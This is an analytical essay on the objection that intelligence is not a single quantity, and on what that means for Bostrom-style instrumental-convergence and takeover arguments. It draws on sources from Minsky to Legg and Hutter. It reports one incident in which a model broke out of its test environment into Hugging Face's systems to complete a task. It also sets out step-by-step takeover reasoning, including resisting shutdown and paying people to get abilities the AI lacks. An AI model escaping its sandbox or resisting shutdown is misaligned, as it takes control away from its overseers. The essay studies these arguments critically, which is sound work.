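# Intelligence as the Ability to Steer Outcomes Across Domains in AI Risk Arguments

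## The objection that intelligence is not one quantity, and the arguments it is aimed at

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe usually start by comparing the intelligence of machines and people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known version of the case, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both suppose that a machine could become far more intelligent than any human. They conclude that such a machine would probably seek power as a means to its goals, and that people might be unable to stop it. Critics object that intelligence is many abilities under one name, so there is no single quantity that a machine could have more of. Defenders reply that the arguments don't depend on such a quantity. They use "intelligence" to mean an ability to bring about chosen outcomes in many different domains, and they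 think a machine could have enough of that ability to be dangerous even if nobody can give it a score.

Some writing about AI does picture intelligence as one quantity, as the critics say. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, presents a "scale of intelligence" on which the village idiot and Einstein sit almost side by side, with the chimpanzee far away. The text describes these gaps as distances between brain designs, which need not lie along a line, but the scale itself is a line. Mike Brock's essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) discusses two newer examples from the AI industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that went into it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, matched successive OpenAI models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler,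 and extended the line to human-level AI by 2027.

### Suitcase words

The objection's most familiar image, the suitcase word, comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In a 1998 interview, *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, Minsky described words such as "consciousness", "learning" and "memory" as suitcases into which people pack jumbles of different ideas. Minsky estimated that "consciousness" covers 40 or 50 separate mechanisms. Because one word covers them all, people assume it names one thing, and then find that thing mysterious. *Suitcase words in Psychology*, from a draft of Minsky's later book *The Emotion Machine*, adds the philosopher Aaron Sloman's remark that the mere existence of a noun tempts people to look for something like temperature or pressure that it refers to.

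Minsky took the same view of intelligence. The *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind* explains the word as a name for the "myth that some single entity or element" accounts for how well a person reasons. Minsky preferred to use it for whichever mental skills people currently admire but cannot yet explain, so it covers less and less as psychology advances. Minsky's declared goal was to build thinking machines, and this view was not scepticism about them. It was a claim about the causes of intelligence, which limits its use to critics of the risk arguments. An ability with many causes can still be measured as one quantity, just as a car's top speed is one number even though hundreds of parts produce it.

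The roboticist Rodney Brooks used this point to criticize forecasts about AI. Brooks (2017) lists seven errors behind such predictions and finds that suitcase words contribute to predictions about both artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with something like the full range of human abilities) and the Singularity, a supposed moment after which AI improves itself in ways no one can foresee. A reader hears that a machine "learns" and pictures a person picking up something new. Yet even in people, the word covers different processes. Learning to use chopsticks has little in common with learning a tune or learning one's way around a city.

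Brooks describes the related error of inferring too much competence from a single performance. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone could eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer those questions. Current models answer them easily. Brooks's remark that no program could follow a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course is also out of date. His point about inference has held up better. People infer one skill from another because human skills usually occur in familiar combinations, and a machine's skills may be combined differently.

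In the same year, the technology writer Kevin Kelly drew a much bolder conclusion in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*: intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Kelly objects that Bostrom's graph treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels. Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale, but nobody has a measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could, yet it is unintelligent in other ways. Similarly, a pocket calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

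Kelly also predicts that machines will exceed people in many respects but that "no one entity will do all we do better", because every design trades one strength against another. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the charge of meaninglessness, since anyone who denies that a machine will outdo people at everything must understand what that would involve, and can do so without a scale of intelligence. A prediction is also open to evidence in a way that a claim about meaning is not. Kelly supports this one with an analogy to physical machines. Two centuries into the industrial age, none of them beats an average person at every physical task. But Kelly grants that machines taken together do beat individual people at running, lifting and cutting, so the analogy leaves open what many specialised systems could do in combination.

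In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University, argues from how people use the word "intelligent". He says that people use it, like "moral" and "rational", to grade a performance. People can think unintelligently and still be thinking, so intelligence is not a mechanism behind thought whose nature science might discover. Someone hopeless at logic may be superb at handling other people, and that is also intelligence, because the standard depends on the context. IQ tests pick out a narrow set of abilities and call them intelligence by stipulation. Crane infers that no scale runs from bacteria up to philosophers, that there is no such thing as superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and that there will be no Singularity.

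The last step is too quick. Crane accepts that people have cognitive capacities and that one can ask what they are. Machines have capacities too, and a system able to break into a power company's network would not lose that skill because "intelligent" is a term of praise. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, made an argument similar to Crane's in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), likening intelligence to beauty and virtue. One reader gave a short version of the defenders' reply in the comments, asking what this had to do with anything and whether Kaplan denied that the technology was getting better at programming, writing and mathematics.

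### Scalars and ability profiles

A *scalar* is a single number by which things can be ranked. Height is a scalar because any two people are either the same height or one is taller. An *ability profile* is a list of separate scores, one for each kind of task, with no overall score.

The ranking of athletes across several events can depend on how their scores are combined. Suppose Ana scores 900 points for running, 700 for throwing and 800 for jumping, while Ben scores 700, 950 and 800. Ben wins on a plain total, by 2,450 to 2,400, but if the organisers count running double, Ana wins by 3,300 to 3,150 with the same performances. A weighted total $w_1a_1 + \dots + w_na_n$ turns a profile of abilities $a_1, \dots, a_n$ into a single number, and whenever each competitor is ahead on something, the choice of weights decides who comes first. Anyone who calls Ben the better athlete has chosen weights,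 knowingly or not. Comparing Kelly's animals raises the same problem, except that there are no organisers to set the weights.

Brock also argues that even if intelligence can be ranked, that does not make it a quantity. The psychologist Joel Michell argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its instances can be ordered and also added, so that one amount consists of smaller amounts. Length meets both conditions, since two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Michell charged that psychologists went straight to building tests without doing the scientific work of showing that mental attributes meet them too. An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group. The scale has no zero, and a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Brock compares the Mohs scale, on which mineralogists rank minerals by which scratches which.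 Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond, which is also just one step above corundum, is about four times as hard as corundum.

Brock's objection is a good one against Altman, who writes of "linearly increasing intelligence", a phrase that has meaning only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. It is equally good against Aschenbrenner's straight line through the school grades. It does much less damage to an argument that depends only on whether one side is more intelligent than the other. The Mohs scale doesn't measure amounts of hardness, but it still lets anyone predict which of two minerals will scratch the other. Kelly's problem is more serious for the risk arguments because, when each side is better at some abilities, there may be no way to rank them overall.

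A single number describes human intelligence better than this objection suggests. As Brock acknowledges, the serious reply came from Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that a child who scored high on one sort of mental test usually scored high on the rest. He inferred that all intellectual work draws on a common function. A post at The New Atlantis endorses Kelly's essay and adds that it makes little sense to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent, but it accepts the correlation and the predictive power of IQ tests. Spearman's finding is about human beings, however, who share the same basic brain structure. It can't be applied to machines without new evidence, which is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* against inferring broad ability from an excellent IQ-test score.

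### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the two sides intelligence realists and intelligence pluralists. Realists hold that a single universal computational process constitutes intelligence wherever it occurs, that science can discover this process, and that one can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, that these processes make sense only in the setting where a creature or system operates, and that comparisons across systems are impossible or meaningless.

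One of the paper's test cases is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled. This method works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. A realist says that ants and people use different approximate solutions to one abstract problem, path planning. A pluralist answers that observers impose the category "path planning", and that ants and humans face different problems because they are different agents in different worlds. The paper treats the two positions as ends of a spectrum. A researcher might believe in one underlying process and still test each domain separately because there is no workable universal test.

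Oldenburg and colleagues claim that these background views lead people to infer different levels of risk from the same data. Their main example is scaling laws, the regular improvement in performance as models and training data grow. Realists see this improvement as progress towards general intelligence, and expect systems that outperform people in every domain and develop the same instrumental goals whatever their purpose. Pluralists see it as better pattern matching on tests that people designed, and worry more about biased software in criminal justice, misinformation and lost jobs.

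This is convincing as a description of two temperaments in the field, though its evidence is a reading of selected texts, and the central pair does not quite fit the claim. For the realist reading, the paper cites Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who called GPT-4 an early form of AGI in 2023. For the pluralist reading, it cites a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, which was written before GPT-4 and so was not drawing the opposite conclusion from the same system.

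More important for the risk arguments, a link between realism and worry does not show that the worry depends on realism. The paper notes that its "realism" joins two separable ideas, that intelligence is a real phenomenon and that it is a single universal capacity. Someone could think that machines have real and growing abilities to get things done without believing in any universal algorithm. Pluralism, meanwhile, does not lead to reassurance. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that if every successful adaptation counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and that pluralists would do better to study other properties, such as danger to other agents. Danger is a relation between a particular system and those it might harm, so researchers can investigate it without a scale of intelligence.

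### The two arguments in steps

Brock's second essay of 2026, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, applies the objection to a comparison Bostrom made in a 2015 interview. Bostrom said that intelligence explains human power over other animals, that machines exceeding human intelligence could have similar power over people, and that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do. Brock replies that the comparison gives the listener a picture of helplessness without identifying which capacities would put people in the gorilla's place. According to Brock, defenders of the comparison still have to specify what the machine could accomplish and how those accomplishments would give it power over people who may resist.

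Meeting that demand means taking the case apart. It consists of two arguments. The convergence argument leads from a system's having aims to its pursuing power or self-protection:

- C1. A system has aims about the future.
- C2. It can tell which means serve those aims.
- C3. Some means serve most aims, whatever they are: staying in operation, gaining resources, keeping one's aims unchanged.
- C4. So the system tends to pursue those means.

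The takeover argument leads from superior abilities to people losing control:

- T1. The system's abilities exceed those of its opponents where it matters.
- T2. The system can turn those abilities into control of resources.
- T3. People and other systems cannot stop it.
- T4. So people lose control.

C3 is the core of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The convergence argument gives a reason to expect a machine to attempt a takeover, and the takeover argument gives a reason to expect the attempt to succeed. A machine that satisfied only one of them might never take over anything. Neither argument explains where such a capable machine would come from, because C1 and T1 assume that it is already running. In his 2016 Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, Maciej Cegłowski, another critic, sets out the premises of Bostrom's case from an earlier starting point, the observation that thinking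 minds exist.

C1 requires less than critics sometimes suppose, because it does not say where a system's goals come from. Kaplan maintains that computers have no goals apart from their instructions, and cites an incident in which OpenAI switched off a model's safeguards and told it to pursue advanced exploitation in a test environment. The model reasoned that material held by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, would help, so it broke out of the test environment and into the company's systems, finished its task and reported the results. Kaplan takes this as proof that the model had no goals of its own. That may be right, but the model still pursued its assigned goal by a means that nobody had told it to use.

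Intelligence enters the two arguments at C2, T1 and T2, so the objection that intelligence is not one quantity applies to those steps. C1 is about aims. C3 is mostly about how the world is arranged, since money, for instance, helps with many projects, whoever has it. T3 depends as much on the opponents and their defences as on the machine. Every proposed definition of intelligence can be tested by substituting the ability it describes for the word "intelligence" in C2, T1 and T2 and checking whether C4 and T4 still follow. The same test can be applied to the record of present language models, using their actual profile of abilities.

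C2 looks the least exposed to this objection. A system that could not read facial expressions or tie a shoelace might still work out that it cannot finish a job once someone has switched it off, because that inference does not require a broad range of abilities. Finding a way to prevent the shutdown is harder, and gaps in the system's abilities begin to matter for that task.

T1 depends mostly on the qualification "where it matters". Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are buried, but this doesn't threaten people because control of the world's resources does not depend on it. Defenders who stop treating intelligence as a single quantity therefore need to list the contests that do matter. At T2, they also need to explain how the abilities used in those contests combine. If taking control requires all of them together (planning, persuasion, breaking into computers and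 getting physical work done), then one weak ability could be enough to keep people safe. If an AI can use a strong ability to obtain the ones it lacks, for example by trading skilfully and paying people to do physical work, then a weakness protects people only as long as nobody is willing to sell it what it lacks.

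## The parody of supersized machines and how to compare abilities without one scale

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, written by Ben Garfinkel and eight co-authors for April Fools' Day 2017, argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It parodies common objections to the idea of superhuman AI. The second of its seven arguments copies the objection that intelligence is not one quantity. In the parody, "human-level largeness" could mean human height, weight or volume, people differ on all three, and there are infinitely many other ways to measure largeness. Any future machine will therefore supposedly be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, as machines are now. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that lamp posts already exceed humans, but only in narrow dimensions.

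The parody's argument is absurd because a container ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person, so it is plainly larger even without a definition of largeness. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless rests on the same mistake of inferring from the lack of an agreed total that no comparison is possible. The parody does not address his separate prediction that no machine will beat people at everything.

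Some people have read too much into the parody. In a LessWrong exchange about *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a reader pointed out that the paper was a prank, and the writer who had brought it up answered that it was still "pretty accurate" about the arguments against AI risk. But size is an unusually easy case because geometry ties its measures together. Doubling every length of a solid steel object increases both its volume and its weight eightfold. No such law ties skill at arithmetic to skill at persuasion, and making a pocket calculator faster doesn't make it more persuasive. The parody refutes a bad inference, but it gives no reason to think that a machine's abilities will rise together, and tests of current models show that they have risen very unevenly.

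### Dominance

The ship beats the person on every measure. This is an example of *dominance*. One ability profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Suppose four abilities matter and someone has scored a human and two AI systems on each.

| | Planning | Persuasion | Engineering | Physical work | Total, equal weights | Total, physical work counted four times |
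|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| System A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 26 | 32 |
| System B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 42 |

System B dominates the human, but System A does not. With equal weights, A beats the human 26 to 20, but if physical work counts four times as much as each other ability, A loses 32 to 35. A leads by 9 points on the first three abilities combined and trails by 3 on physical work, so the human comes out ahead once physical work counts more than three times as much as each of the others. B stays ahead of the human under any nonnegative weights that aren't all zero. If $b_i$ and $h_i$ are the scores of B and the human on ability $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that ability, then B's lead is $\sum_i w_i(b_i - h_i)$, and every difference $b_i - h_i$ is positive.

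Dominance also requires little measurement, because it depends only on who is better at each ability. Squaring all the planning scores, for example, would not change the result. Brock's complaint that nobody has shown mental abilities to be true quantities therefore does not undermine it.

The drawback is that dominance doesn't rank many pairs, including A and the human. If a coin toss settled which of two systems was better at each ability, one would dominate the other in 1 case in 8 with four abilities, and in 1 in 512 with ten. Dominance is more likely when abilities tend to go together, but a finer list of abilities can always eliminate it. If we split physical work into plumbing, nursing and gymnastics, B may be worse than people at one of them.

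Some rules fall between dominance and a single total. One can rank A above the human if every reasonable set of weights does so. In the example, this only requires agreeing that physical work counts less than three times as much as each other ability. The philosophers Hedden and Nebel mention such rules, which the economist Amartya Sen studied, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024). These rules still leave some pairs unranked, but fewer than dominance does.

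The best-known definitions of superhuman AI are closer to dominance than to a scale, so they don't require combining abilities into a total score. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which allows a few exceptions and excludes domains that people don't care about.

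Both are probably more than the risk arguments need. System A scores 9, 7 and 8 on planning, persuasion and engineering, and the human scores 5 on each, so A dominates the human on those three abilities. If they decide the contests that T1 is about, A's clumsiness would not protect anyone. Once a defender of the takeover argument has named the abilities that matter, an overall score would add nothing to the argument.

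### Composite scores

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any such score would be arbitrary anyway. They imagine someone carefully listing the types of task, giving each a weight, testing a system on all of them, and combining the results with a formula that heavily penalizes gross incompetence at something important. One such scoring method might put the system's intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

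Two papers from October 2025 had already provided a real Model X and Model Y. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits human cognition into ten broad abilities, following a standard theory from intelligence testing, and weights each at 10%. A score of 100% represents a well-educated adult with no gaps. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

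Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, kept the ability scores and changed the formula. The objection was that a plain average lets a strength make up for a complete absence of something else. Fourati used the family of generalised means,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores and a lower $p$ lets weak scores drag the result down further. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 58% (the difference from 57% is immaterial). The geometric mean, which is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, gives 16%, and the harmonic mean, at $p = -1$, gives 0%. Fourati's preferred measure averages over all the values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and comes to 24%.

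The 16% also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would normally make the result zero. Fourati instead replaces zeros with a tiny positive constant, and a larger constant would have produced a higher score. Fourati supports the 24% by pointing out that a version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. That is weak support, since nothing makes percentages on the two scales comparable.

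All these formulas nonetheless rank GPT-5 at least as high as GPT-4, because GPT-5 scores higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. No formula that rewards higher scores can reverse that order. The size of the gap, however, depends on an arbitrary choice of formula. GPT-5's score is roughly twice GPT-4's on the plain average and more than three times GPT-4's on Fourati's measure.

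Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel would want. They describe their weights as "one of many possible configurations" and warn that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the profile with the total. They also define several dangerous systems separately from AGI, including a "Cyberwarfare AI" that can carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, a "Pandemic AI" that can create new pathogens, and a "Self-Sustaining AI" that can gain resources and defend its own existence. They note that some strategically relevant systems of this kind could arrive before AGI. A person worried about power grids would learn more from whether a Cyberwarfare AI exists than from any change in the AGI score.

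### Letting the abilities vote

Perhaps one could avoid choosing weights by letting the measures vote, with one system ranking above another if it wins on more of them. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this on published results for language models in 57 subjects. In formal logic they compared three models on accuracy, speed and brevity:

- accuracy: GPT-4, then Qwen1.5, then GPT-3.5
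- speed: Qwen1.5, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4
- brevity: GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, then Qwen1.5

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote among the measures produces a cycle with no best model. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's ranks gets rid of the circles, but adding another model can then reverse the order of two existing ones. In high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added a sixteenth model, Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. GPT-3.5 then ranked above Claude 3 Opus, though neither model had changed. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

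These are instances of a general result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow asked which procedures can turn many people's preferences into one collective ordering. With three or more options, no procedure meets a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of preferences. Measures of performance can take the place of the people.

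However, the theorem covers every possible input, and real measures may follow a pattern. Gordienko and colleagues show that voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be placed along a single line so that each measure has one peak and models rank lower on it the further they are from that peak. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. So whether a set of systems has a consistent overall ranking is partly an empirical question. But their measures include speed and length of answer, and results for those do not show whether measures of planning or persuasion would follow the same pattern.

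Another difficulty arises when abilities are measured on different kinds of scale. Some scales, like the Mohs scale, give only an order. Others, like Celsius, also give meaningful differences, and others, like length, give meaningful ratios as well. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about concepts that mix these kinds. Suppose the dimensions fall into groups that can't be compared with each other. Suppose the overall ranking must cover every case, depend only on the dimensions, place whatever is better on every dimension higher, never jump because of a tiny change, and stay the same when the units change. Then a single group of dimensions must determine the whole ranking. For democracy, this could mean that voter turnout has no bearing on which of two countries is more democratic.

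Hedden and Nebel think the mistake is in the condition about units. Converting weights from pounds to kilograms changes the numbers but not the objects, unlike making every object heavier. A framework that contains only numbers cannot distinguish these two changes, so a harmless rule about units becomes a strong claim about real differences. If the framework instead uses quantities such as 5 kg, that claim needs its own argument, and without it many ways of combining the dimensions become available.

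This counts against Kelly's view that having many dimensions makes "smarter" meaningless. Hedden and Nebel are sympathetic to the view that any two things can be ranked overall. But they don't recommend a method of combining dimensions, and they allow that for some concepts there may be no fact about which method is right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge of arbitrariness therefore survives in a limited form, since an overall ranking of intelligences is possible but logic alone doesn't determine which ranking to use.

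### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the concept of general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Generality in this sense comes in degrees, but not along a single scale. They can still say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", because that comparison holds under nearly any choice of weights and so doesn't require a single scale.

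They add that human abilities are narrow too. People cannot detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and most human plans would fail quickly at the bottom of the sea. Judging a language model by how it copes in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as a dolphin judging people by how they cope in the sea. They conclude that using people as the standard for general intelligence is anthropocentric. This is a reasonable point about the definition, but it matters less for the risk arguments. A takeover would have to succeed in the environments that people live in and depend on, so a list of abilities drawn from those environments is the right one.

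Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that AI has *strange intelligence*, which combines serious deficits and superhuman skills in a single system. Schwitzgebel introduced the term in a 2023 blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*, and credited it to Chilson's then unpublished work. The opposite is familiar intelligence, which resembles human intelligence in its results or in how it achieves them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider dogs more familiar than octopuses, and AI stranger than either. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. If they are right, no such AI will surpass humans in every human ability.

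Odd failures therefore prove less than critics suppose. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet an image classifier will give it a very wrong label. Some critics conclude that these programs never learned what the labels mean. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. The errors came from an unfamiliar method of classifying that works well on most pictures. Humans make errors too when they see optical illusions, and we don't take that as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

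Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the critics' mistake to the linear picture of intelligence, in which one blunder no human would make puts a system far below us. That seems a little unfair to the linear picture, since even a high scorer on a single scale can slip up, but their conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. A failure is evidence about that task and similar ones, and it counts against the takeover argument only if those tasks test an ability that matters for takeover.

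The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people who expect AI to become human-like before it becomes superhuman could be caught off guard. A system might be far ahead of people in some dangerous ability while still failing at things a child can do.

### Whether the blind spots would matter

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, calls the objection "a quibble" in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* and quotes the supersized-machines parody at length. He accepts that intelligence has many facets and that current AI is far above people on some and far below on others. He proposes defining AGI as the point at which people can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than humans. The exact moment may be hard to identify, just as it is hard to name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, but at some point it has happened.

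That definition in effect requires AI to match or beat people at everything, and Reeves immediately notices that adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. He replies that his argument doesn't need them to be. Humans can irrigate deserts, wipe out diseases and drive a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. Whatever chimpanzees do better stopped mattering long ago. This argument is stronger than the definition it replaces, because it shows that one species can control another's fate without matching or beating it at everything. It also depends on the power to reshape the world rather than on intelligence in general.

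The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whose criticism had prompted the post, ended up agreeing with much of it but replied that one disagreement remained. He thinks that however skilled AI systems become, they will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to people and really are bad for the systems themselves. His example is Elon Musk, whom he does not consider dumb but who, he says, keeps falling for thoughtless conspiracy theories. Easwaran argues that a system that controls which tasks it takes on can learn to avoid its weaknesses, much as people switch on the light before entering a dark room, but that a system attempting something really big has less choice and will end up having to do things it is very bad at.

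Easwaran does not think this removes the danger. He expects an AI catastrophe, if there is one, to look weirder than the usual stories, in which the machine smoothly solves each problem it meets. That seems right, and it makes it harder to argue confidently either way about a takeover. Taking over the world is such a large project that a system attempting it would have to do some tasks it was bad at. But a blind spot helps an opponent only if the opponent finds it in time and can exploit it. Humans have many damaging blind spots that chimpanzees have never been able to exploit. People are better placed than chimpanzees because they can study the machines in advance and test them for weaknesses, although developers will also try to fix the weaknesses that testing reveals.

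## Legg and Hutter's definition: success across many environments

Reeves's comparison with chimpanzees depends on what humans can get done, regardless of how they think. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter had already tried to define intelligence that way. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 earlier definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition, on which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments".

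Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced 70 definitions of intelligence to one, though some of the 70 don't mention goals. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and Lewis Terman defined it as the ability to think abstractly. *Universal Intelligence* deals with such cases by separating success from the abilities that produce it. Reasoning, planning and learning help an agent succeed, and an agent that lacked one of them would do badly in some environments. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore doesn't need to list these abilities, and it allows for useful ones that no human has.

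A success-based definition is compatible with Minsky's view that intelligence has many causes. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes Anne Anastasi's view that intelligence is "not a single, unitary ability" but a composite of the functions people need to survive and advance in their culture. They regard her view as a success-based definition much like their own.

### From the sentence to a formula

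To make the sentence mathematical, Legg and Hutter describe every situation as an exchange of signals. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment's rules determine what earns it. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one, which is right half the time, because the other guesses are each right only a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Because the agent only sends signals, a robot's arms count as part of the environment, and stronger arms don't make the agent more intelligent.

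The formula's first ingredient is $V_\mu^\pi$, the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Which agent has the higher total can depend on when they are compared. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another spends 80 steps exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose how much early rewards should count relative to later ones, so they made that weighting part of each environment and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

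The second ingredient is a weight for each environment. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate, even those with chance events. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. An environment's weight depends on its *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, but most irregular strings of that length have no short program. The weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

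Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents favour simple explanations. On an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong. Under this weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

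The agent's *universal intelligence* is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over the set $E$ of all these environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program would score higher by keeping a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, since that method exploits simple regularities in almost any environment. Kelly's pocket calculator would score badly for the same reason as Deep Blue.

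Legg and Hutter's measure, the best-known mathematical reply to critics of a single scale of intelligence, is itself a single number, and they list it as a virtue that it compares agents "on a single scale". Its weights have a new source, the lengths of programs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel considered the weights in other composite scores arbitrary, but Legg and Hutter write that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria". No program can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave it to later work to approximate it with a test.

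### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In the theory, each language corresponds to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the one they use to measure length the reference machine. A toy example with only three environments shows how the choice of reference machine can matter.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
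|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | | |
| Program length and weight, first language | 1 bit, 1/2 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| Program length and weight, second language | 1 bit, 1/2 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 0.4875 | 0.40 |

In the first language, A scores $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.125 \times 0.2 = 0.525$, and B scores slightly higher, at 0.55. In the second language, the programs for environments 2 and 3 are each one bit longer. That halves the weight of the environments in which B does better, so A wins by 0.4875 to 0.40, even though neither agent has changed.

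Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. They relied on a theorem that switching languages changes every program length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But each bit of difference doubles or halves a weight, so even a ten-bit translator can change weights by a factor of about a thousand. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple, and admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to identify the simplest one.

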